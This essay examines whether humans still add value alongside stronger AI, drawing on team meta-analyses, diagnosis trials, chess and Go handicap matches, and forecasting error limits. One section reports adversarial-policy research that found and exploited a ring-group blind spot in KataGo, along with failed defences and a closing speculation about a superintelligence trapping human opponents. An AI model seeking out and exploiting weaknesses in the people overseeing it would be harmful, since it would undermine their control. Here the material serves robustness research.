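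Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to have found the exact error correlation above which no rule based on the two sides' answers and confidence can produce synergy. They derive their formula for accuracies near 50 percent, about what guessing would achieve, but illustrate it with judges who are right 75 or 80 percent of the time. For two equally accurate judges, the formula gives a threshold of 2.25 at 75 percent accuracy and 3.2 at 80 percent. Correlations cannot exceed 1, so the formula sets no limit at either accuracy.

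Their data are more useful than the formula. Among 4,000 human–machine pairs from the image experiment, those whose error correlations were below the estimated threshold scored an average of 4.2 points higher than their better member. The others gained 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This supports the idea that shared errors limit synergy, but it doesn't give a cut-off that could be applied to highly accurate AI.

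### What experiments find

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The analysis used 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation. On average, assisted humans did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

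Augmentation is fairly easy to achieve when the AI is stronger, since always deferring is enough, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes.

The average also combines experiments with very different results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54) but better than people alone (*g* = 0.74). Based on these last two figures, assisted people seem to have closed a little over half the gap between unaided people and the AI.

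Two tasks from one of the experiments show the same pattern. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and people with the AI 69 percent. If the errors were independent, people needed to override the AI only about 2.2 times as often when it was wrong as when it was right to match the AI alone, and they didn't manage that. On images of birds, the AI was also right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, though nobody tested that explanation directly.

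An October 2026 update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI. AI agents searched the literature, chose the studies and extracted the numbers under rules the researchers registered in advance. The update includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

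The drop in the estimate from −0.23 to −0.35 isn't evidence that teams are getting worse, because the intervals overlap widely and the two analyses cover different systems and tasks. Removing outliers from the newer data changes its estimate to −0.20. Both analyses found no synergy on average, even though the type of AI changed between them.

The averages don't predict how a particular team will perform, because results varied greatly between experiments in both analyses. The update also found that smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone. The automated process may also have missed studies or misread them. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agreed with 90 percent of the initial screening decisions and 83 percent of those made after reading the full papers.

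Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn when to override the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and finds tentative evidence of more synergy where participants were told whether their answers had been right. AI explanations were associated with positive synergy when people also received this feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. The studies differed in other ways too, so these comparisons don't establish that feedback was the cause. But they fit the override condition, since people can hardly learn when an AI is unreliable if nobody tells them when it was wrong.

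### Medical diagnosis

Doctors are a good test because they are trained experts and may have knowledge that the AI lacks. The 2025 trial *From Tool to Teammate* randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose cases with either traditional resources or a custom version of GPT. In the AI group, the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians with traditional resources scored 75 percent. Those with the AI scored 85 percent when its opinion came before theirs and 82 percent when it came after. The AI alone scored 90 percent.

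AI assistance therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the clinicians and the AI in one arrangement and about half in the other. The trial found augmentation but no synergy. It also doesn't establish that adding clinicians worsened the AI's results, because the differences between the assisted groups and the AI alone were not statistically significant.

Ordinary chatbot access had helped much less in an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians may have prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test these explanations. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical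 Care* (2026) notes that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory. It also describes another trial, of 92 physicians, in which GPT-4 raised scores on patient-management decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

However, one result shows that people much weaker than an AI can sometimes add to it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students diagnosed three written cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it, and they also did better than the model alone. With only three cases, the result could depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

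Gains on written cases may not carry over to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0 percent of the others, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. Because failures were rare, even perfect help could have lowered the rate by only about two percentage points. The trial had no group treated by AI alone, so it tested only whether AI helps clinicians.

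### When the AI is almost always right

As an AI's error rate approaches zero, the most a person can add to its score also approaches zero. The override condition also becomes harder to meet. For a person who is right 80 percent of the time, the required ratio reaches about 250 when the AI is 99.9 percent accurate. Better tools could slow this increase by making the person more accurate, but the ratio would stay the same only if the person's odds of being right rose as fast as the AI's.

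Learning when to override the AI also becomes harder. If the AI makes one error in 1,000 cases, a doctor who reviews 20 cases a day will see an error about once every 50 working days. Even with perfect feedback, the doctor will have very few examples to learn from. Planted errors could provide more practice, but they might not resemble the real ones.

A team can limit its losses by rarely overriding the AI, though this means giving up most of its own influence on the result. If it overrides the AI in no more than 1 percent of cases, it can't fall more than one percentage point behind the AI, however good the AI is. This bound assumes, as the inclusion argument does, that the AI gives the team its honest best answer.

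The bound is on accuracy, which counts every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others. If letting an AI's error through does 100 times as much harm as overriding a correct answer, the required ratio falls by a factor of 100. At 99 percent accuracy it drops from 24.75 to about 0.25, and the person should then act on every disagreement. This could apply to a reviewer who can delay a risky operation with little harm. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest that keeping people involved in radiology and bail decisions may be worthwhile if they reduce rare but very harmful errors, even though the AI is more accurate on average.

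### Dividing tasks, dialogue and goals

The override arithmetic applies when a person and an AI answer the same question and someone then chooses between the answers. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Teams can also divide the work, so that nobody has to judge a stronger party's answer. Only three experiments in that analysis assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their average synergy was positive (*g* = 0.22) but, with four effect sizes, far from statistically significant.

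The 2026 update has more evidence that dividing the work helps. Experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation and more synergy than the others. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments, because they examined many characteristics without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Any benefit to quality could also disappear if the AI no longer has weak spots.

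Dialogue can produce an answer that neither side had at the start. On a question with many possible answers, both might begin with wrong ones, and an objection from the person might lead the AI to the right one. The gain still can't exceed the AI's error rate, but it can include cases that the person would have got wrong alone. Guo and colleagues exclude such conversations from their results. On open-ended work such as designing a building, there may be no error rate to limit the gain, because a good design can nearly always be improved. In the 2024 analysis, the average synergy on tasks that involved creating something was positive (*g* = 0.19, from 34 effect sizes) but not significantly different from zero. It was significantly better than the loss on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options.

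Somebody also has to decide what the task is. A city might ask an AI for the transport plan with the shortest average journey and get one that leaves a district without a bus. The plan would still count as correct in any experiment that scored it against the question. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, judges that human scientists are still better than AI at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable. This is an expert's assessment of present systems, and later ones may choose research questions better than people do.

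Questions about what people want are partly different, because people have evidence about their own wishes that an AI may lack. In Amin and colleagues' model, this is a case of low overlap, so a person could have something to add however strong the AI is. But that advantage would shrink if the AI learned to predict, better than people themselves can, what they would want after seeing the results.

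## Chess and Go: what happened when machines became stronger

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that can beat them. IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in a match in 1997. Since then, people have played alongside chess programs, called engines, and against them with a head start. Computers took about two decades longer to beat the best players at Go, which is a harder game for them.

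### Freestyle chess

In freestyle chess, players may use any help to choose their moves, from computers or other people. It resembles correspondence chess, where a move can take days, but is much faster. According to ChessBase's *Eighth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament with $16,000 prize fund*, the first big tournament took place in May and June 2005, with 45 minutes a game plus 5 seconds a move in the main stage.

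Machines playing alone did badly in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament. *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) reported that two versions of Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, were eliminated in the main section. When four entrants remained, *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, two amateurs using three computers won the tournament, beating teams of strong grandmasters. *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) gives the amateurs' US ratings as 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary club level.

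Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process (reproduced in The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition*, 2010). He repeated this rule, which some people call Kasparov's Law, in an interview with Communications of the ACM, and said he was sure it held in every field where people and machines cooperate.

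One tournament is weak evidence for a law, and Kasparov's comparison leaves out a machine that runs the better process without a human. The amateurs were much weaker players than their engines, so they could rarely have found a better move themselves, but they could decide which positions to analyse further and which engine to trust. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes the human's job in such teams as mostly choosing between programs that gave conflicting advice, a choice that a program now makes.

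### When the human stopped helping

Later tournaments were closer. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that a team running Hydra, which had failed in the first tournament, won the second. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who took part in 2006, reports that an engine playing without human help tied for first in that year's main tournament with 6.5 points out of 8. Three other engines playing alone failed in the tie-breaks, but so did a grandmaster with an engine and the reigning champions with Hydra.

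In 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first among 112 entrants in the main stage of a Freestyle tournament, ChessBase reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It did less well in the final. Nickel reports in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the team of Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won, with three other human–engine teams half a point behind. He credits much of these teams' success to the openings they had prepared. By then, good engines could keep up with most teams, but the best teams still seemed to have an edge. None of these events compared entrants with and without a human on the same engine and hardware, so we can't tell from them how much of the edge came from the person.

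*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 study, compared the quality of moves rather than results. It used Stockfish 4, a newer and stronger engine, to assess 850 performances by freestyle entrants from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by computers from the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but they did slightly worse than the computers on the average size of their errors. Because the two measures gave different results and some freestyle entrants were engines playing alone, the study is only weak evidence of a human advantage, even for those years.

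People seem to have stayed useful for longer in correspondence chess, which gave them time for research. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship in 2022, gives two examples from his own games. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he describes a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines of the time to calculate. In 2017, he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new opening move that he thought of himself and then confirmed by computer. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which discusses a 2018 database of games, also says that humans and engines research openings together.

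Edwards thinks engines with neural networks changed this within about two years. Players can still hope to exploit small advantages through very long manoeuvres, and he tried to do so in the world championship final. He needed 37 moves to provoke one pawn advance. He believed he could force the next one too, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw. The game was drawn after 119 moves.

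These accounts suggest that people stopped contributing reliably in slow chess around 2020, and probably earlier in faster games. The evidence is mostly the judgement of experienced players. Correspondence tournaments can't test this, because every entrant is a person using an engine, with no engine playing alone for comparison. People could still contribute slightly without affecting the results.

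### Perfect play as a ceiling

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and its rules can bring every game to an end. In principle, one could therefore work backwards from the final positions and label every position a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position already labelled a win for that player. It is a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. Otherwise it is a draw. The label of the starting position is called the value of the game.

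Nobody has computed the result of chess under perfect play, but experts have long believed it is a draw. The Spectator (2022) quotes Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, to that effect. If they are right, a player who never makes a losing mistake can't lose, even to a superintelligence that understands the position far more deeply.

In some chess endings, the limit on a stronger player's advantage is known exactly. Computers have worked out whether each position with up to seven pieces is a win, a loss or a draw, and stored the results in databases called tablebases. A person who follows a tablebase from a drawn position will draw against any opponent, however intelligent.

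The full game shows signs of the same limit. In Steinitz's 20-game match of 1886, 75 percent of games had a winner, compared with under 25 percent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches. The Spectator attributes the difference to modern players making far fewer mistakes, and games between engines produce a winner even less often.

Correspondence players with engines now draw almost every game. Jon Edwards became world champion with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, held before engines, with 12 more wins than losses. In the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one contributor notes that only the last-placed player in Edwards's final won or lost more than two games. Another recalls a recent tournament with 54 draws and one decisive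 game. Edwards reports that strong events now regularly end with every game drawn.

Suppose a correspondence player drew 98 of 100 games against a perfect opponent and lost the other two. The perfect opponent would score 51 percent, a lead of about 7 Elo points. Nobody knows how often these players would draw against perfect play. The draw rates above come from games between similarly equipped people, and a stronger opponent might steer the game into positions that today's engines misjudge, so the true lead could be larger.

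A high draw rate can also hide differences in skill that harder problems would reveal. Engine tournaments often start games from chosen positions where one side is already in some difficulty, and players in Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* discuss a trial of such openings in correspondence chess. Another proposal, which readers debate under ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same*, splits the points 3–1 instead of 2–2 when a drawn game ends with one side ahead in material. Both ideas help separate players who would otherwise draw, but two perfect players would still tie if each played both sides of every opening.

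In Go on the reduced 9-by-9 board, more analysis corrects little once the main lines are near perfect. The 2026 update of KataGo's opening books for this board contains about 70 percent more data than the previous edition. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), the great majority of openings previously judged to be draws are still draws, although the assessments of some rarer moves changed a lot.

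### Giving away a knight or a queen

Unaided people lose almost every game they play against a top engine without a handicap, so those results reveal little about the size of the gap. Handicap games are more informative. In chess, the engine starts without one of its pieces, and the piece whose removal makes the match even is a measure of the engine's lead over that opponent.

Most of the recent results come from versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on a neural network. The table shows the human players' share of the points, counting a draw as half a point. In the time column, "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

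| Date | Human | Handicap | Human's time | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 70% of 10 games |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | 17% of 18 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 32% of 14 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 12.5% of 16 |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 32% of 14 |
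| November 2025 | 17 players rated 1900–2463 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 29% of 31 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 59% of 34 |

All the named players are grandmasters, and the Lenderman match was unofficial. Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025), but Navara won comfortably and Liang lost heavily nine months later. The main change between the two matches was a neural network trained specially for odds games. The training used games against an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024).

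Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs, writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, expected the larger handicap of a rook to help him more than it did. Kaufman also offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over a series of games in which it gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Xiong was the only player with a winning score in more than 400 games by masters and grandmasters at the time limit shown. Even he lost more games than he won on his first day.

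More thinking time helps people a great deal. In Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, players had 90 minutes each while Leela moved at blitz speed, with up to 12 games running at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares these games with three-minute games against elite grandmasters and estimates that the longer time limit gave the humans about 600 Elo points. It also estimates that in slow chess, Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it started without a rook, and with one rated about 2600 if it started without a knight. By these estimates, an elite grandmaster could need a handicap of more than a rook for an even three-minute game, but less than a knight for an even long one.

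The estimate for slow games at knight odds, where the engine starts without one of its knights, rests on very few games. The best evidence is an eight-game match in January 2025 between Leela and Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, who had 60 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move. Benjamin led 4–3 before the last game, according to a post quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), so he scored at least half the points.

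### What the odds bound

An even match at knight odds doesn't rule out an engine that could give larger odds. When a side starts in a lost position, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so perfect play can't guide its choice. Its best move is the one its actual opponent is most likely to answer badly. Leela improved at odds chess by learning what strong human opponents tend to do, and a superintelligence with a better model of its opponent might be able to give larger odds.

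People can also learn the machine's habits. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a player describes beating the knight-odds program with an old opening line. Such a win shows that one line works against one program, but it is weaker evidence of how the player would do against an unfamiliar engine of the same strength.

Some handicaps are too large for any opponent to overcome. Anyone who knows how to force checkmate with a king and queen against a lone king can do it against a superintelligence. The gap between such a person and perfect play, measured in pieces, is therefore finite. That limit comes from the rules of chess and is far looser than the estimates from matches.

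In all of these matches, the engine played unaided people. A person who could consult a top engine would hardly ever lose when starting a knight ahead, and correspondence players with engines seldom lose even without a head start. An engine's advantage over an unaided grandmaster, worth a knight or a rook, can therefore shrink to almost nothing in a slow game if the grandmaster has a comparable engine. This is an example of the inclusion argument, since the person can simply play the engine's moves.

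### Two stones in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, surrounding territory and capturing each other's stones. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in an even match. Ten years later Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Shin started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points.

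Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin said before the match that people could not beat AI in an even game, but that a three-stone handicap would put him ahead. Some analysts had suggested he might need as many as six stones. Shin lost the first game on 17 July 2026 after an unusual second move by KataGo spoiled a month of preparation. He won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

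Shin had no AI during the games, but his preparation relied on what people have learned from machines. In the second game he played more than 50 moves of a memorised sequence without error, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the commentator Park Jung-sang thought even a three-stone match would have been difficult for people without a decade of training with AI.

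Three games are too few to show that two stones make the sides equal. A player with a 30 percent chance of winning each game would win a three-game match about 22 percent of the time. Shin said he couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently at this handicap. The time limits also favoured him. He had five hours a game plus 30-second periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

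### A losing pattern in KataGo

People had already beaten KataGo without a handicap in a very different way. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to defeat it. This program learned by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, rather than against itself as Go programs ordinarily do, and it could also query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

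The attacking program found a weakness in KataGo, which misjudges large ring-shaped groups of stones. It got KataGo to form such a group and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The program won 97 percent of games against KataGo even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be much stronger than any human.

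Yet the attacker is bad at Go. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. Elo ratings cannot describe this cycle, because they put all players in a single order.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the program's games. He then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Wang and colleagues note that a professional who received nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or AI. If so, the gap between a professional and perfect play is less than nine stones, even though KataGo lost with the same head start. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs.

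*Average strength* is how well a player does against the opponents it normally meets. *Worst-case strength* is how well it does against the opponent best suited to beating it. KataGo's average strength is far above any human's, but its worst-case strength is low, so a bound based on average strength doesn't rule out the stronger side losing badly. In this case, people had help from a tool much weaker at Go than either KataGo or Pelrine, and they no longer needed it once it had found the weakness.

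### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the pattern to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two of their own. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each of the three defences. In the table, search is roughly the number of positions the defending program examines before each move. They estimated that a search of 64 was enough to make the December 2023 network superhuman.

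| Defending program | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on examples | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on examples | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on examples | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more examples | 65,536 | 56% |
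| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 percent win rate comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The rates in the table come from several attackers, so they don't show a simple trend over time. The 91 percent rate came from an entirely new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring.

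The defences did make attacks harder. After training against an attacker, KataGo typically lost only a few percent of games to it, unless KataGo searched very little. One attacker won 81 percent of games against the version with nine rounds of training when that version searched 512 positions, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. Each defence held up well against old attacks but failed against new ones, which often took a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defender.

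A human expert copied several of the new attacks. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes Pelrine's win in March 2024 against the December 2023 network, although KataGo was playing with almost no search. According to the same page, one new attack is difficult for people to learn and needs greater precision as KataGo searches more.

These tests cover networks up to May 2024. It is unclear whether the KataGo that Shin faced in July 2026 still had the weakness, because reports of his wins describe careful territorial play and a fight in the centre, not the ring pattern. Tseng and colleagues think full protection may be possible with a much larger collection of attacks, or with a defender that keeps learning while opponents search for its flaws.

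### What carries over from games

The ceiling on results applies only to tasks that have an attainable best outcome. A chess player who never errs can force a draw. Research and business offer no such guarantee, so a company with a good medicine can make no mistakes and still lose its market to a rival with a better one.

Games are also fairer than many contests outside them. Both sides start with equal or agreed material, see the whole board and take turns, and neither can add pieces or change the rules. Outside games, a side that gains an early advantage can often use it to get more resources before the next contest, so a handicap that was enough at the start might stop being enough.

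Correspondence players can keep up because strong engines run on an affordable desktop computer. Their draws are evidence of how people do with tools nearly as good as anyone's. We can't infer from them how people would do if the best AI were available only to its developer or were itself the opponent. The correspondence results also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed is decisive in chess, since the machine's lead over assisted people can almost disappear when players have plenty of time.

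The history of freestyle chess is a reason not to assume that a human role will last. People could still improve on an engine's play for years after engines could beat them, but much of what they contributed was a procedure that programs could later carry out. This period could be longer in fields where people have knowledge that machines lack, or much shorter if AI improves faster than chess engines did.

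A superintelligence seems likely to have hidden weaknesses too. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because weaknesses should be easy to remove in a game with few legal moves and a program far above human level, and they point out that image classifiers and language models also fail badly under attack. But Wang and colleagues could practise as often as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed. A superintelligence that noticed its losses and corrected the cause might give people only one chance to use a weakness. It could also search for weaknesses in its human opponents, who might not recognise a trap that nobody has set before.

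## Forecasting and persuasion: are people already near the limit?

Correspondence chess players who use engines seem close to the best result the game allows. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to a similar limit in forecasting and persuasion without strong AI.

### The two predictions and the reply

In "AI as Normal Technology," a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction applies particularly to teams of people, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

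Their reason is *irreducible error*, the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available information. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute it to randomness in the events themselves. They think it is high in both forecasting and persuasion and that people already perform close to the limit it sets, but they offer no measurement or calculation to support this. Their word "meaningfully" also allows for some human shortfall. Many forecasters are badly *calibrated*, which means that the events they call 70 percent likely don't happen 70 percent of the time, and persuaders run out of patience. Narayanan and Kapoor regard these limitations as minor and are unsure how much to allow for them.

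The condition about self-interest rules out many tests of AI persuasion. In some of the tests that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, people only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do without any persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such tests show whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act.

The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It argues that the best person in a city of a million will outdo the best in a village of 100 because talent varies so much. It adds that past observers would have set the limit too low. They would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual *superforecasters* (people who consistently do better than others in forecasting tournaments) in 2010, and unassisted teams of superforecasters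 in 2020. The group makes the same argument about persuasion, saying that someone who had seen only one village could not have predicted a speaker as charismatic as Steve Jobs.

This history shows that earlier forecasters were below the limit, but it doesn't show how far below it today's teams are. The group concedes that forecasting may have little room left to improve. Both sides therefore accept that a limit exists but disagree about how far good human teams are from it.

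The restriction to simple tools makes the prediction easier to test, because a team with the strongest AI could just copy its forecasts.

### The floor under forecasting error

Researchers often measure forecasts with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, then

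expected Brier score = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The second term is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and the first remains even when the forecaster knows the chance exactly. For an event with a true chance of 70 percent, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.22 for someone who says 60 percent and 0.25 for someone who says 50 percent. If a human team says 60 percent, a superintelligence with the same information can improve on the team's expected score by at most 0.01.

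Better information lowers the minimum expected score. Suppose 70 percent is the right forecast for anyone who has seen only the national polls. Suppose also that a local survey would divide such elections into two equally common groups, and that the candidate wins 90 percent of the time in one and 50 percent in the other. A forecaster with the survey would have an expected score of (0.09 + 0.25)/2, or 0.17. Someone who knew the result in advance would score 0.

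The forecaster without the survey, who says 70 percent every time, is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.04 worse than the one who has it. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has reached the lowest possible error. An AI could do better than a well-calibrated team by finding evidence the team lacks, or by noticing something the team missed in evidence they both have. In the first case, the team could catch up by getting the same evidence.

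Real scores put a loose limit on the gap. ForecastBench is a continuing test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's earlier report on the test, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave superforecasters a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 0.101. A forecaster who knew every answer would have scored 0, beating the superforecasters by only 0.081.

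The score alone doesn't show how much of that 0.081 was avoidable. A perfect forecaster would also score 0.081 if the true chance on every question were about 9 or 91 percent. But if careful research could have settled most of the questions in advance, the lowest achievable score would be close to zero. Beating the superforecasters over enough questions would show that the lowest achievable score is below theirs. If nobody beats them, they may already be at that limit, or everyone may be missing the same evidence.

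A small gap in Brier score can still be valuable. Suppose a prediction market charges 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens. A trader who knows the true chance is 70 percent expects to make 10 cents on each contract, a return of about 17 percent, although the Brier scores of the trader and the market differ by only 0.01.

A gap of that size is also hard to detect. On events like this one, the perfect forecaster scores 0.07 better than the 60 percent forecaster when the event happens and 0.13 worse when it doesn't. The expected gap reaches about two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only after more than 300 independent questions, so a lead that would make a trader rich could easily go undetected in a shorter contest.

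### How far ahead anyone can forecast a chaotic system

In some systems, much better information extends a forecast only slightly. A system is *chaotic* if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose a forecaster's measurement of the starting state has an error *e*, this error doubles every *d* days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*. The forecast then lasts for

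*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

If errors double daily, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by log₂ 1,000 days, or about ten. Measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by only about 20. A superintelligence with instruments a thousand times more precise than a human team's could therefore forecast about ten days further ahead, assuming both understand the system equally well. If their instruments were also equally precise, neither could forecast further than the other.

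The formula limits forecasts of the system's exact state, but some averages remain predictable for much longer. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. The limit also applies only to a forecaster who doesn't intervene in the system. Someone who can intervene may be able to cause an outcome without having predicted it.

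Political events don't seem to become unpredictable nearly this fast. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. If errors doubled daily, forecasting 240 days further ahead would require a starting error 2²⁴⁰ times smaller, which no amount of skill could provide. The regular forecasters were probably making poor use of the evidence they had. Superforecasters may be doing the same to a lesser degree, so the remaining gap on political questions has to be measured through forecasting contests.

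### Forecasting contests in 2026

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Market questions come from prediction platforms and are more often about one-off events, for which past data are less useful.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. AI systems had caught up with superforecasters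 on dataset questions in May, and 17 submissions ranked above them in preliminary results by July.

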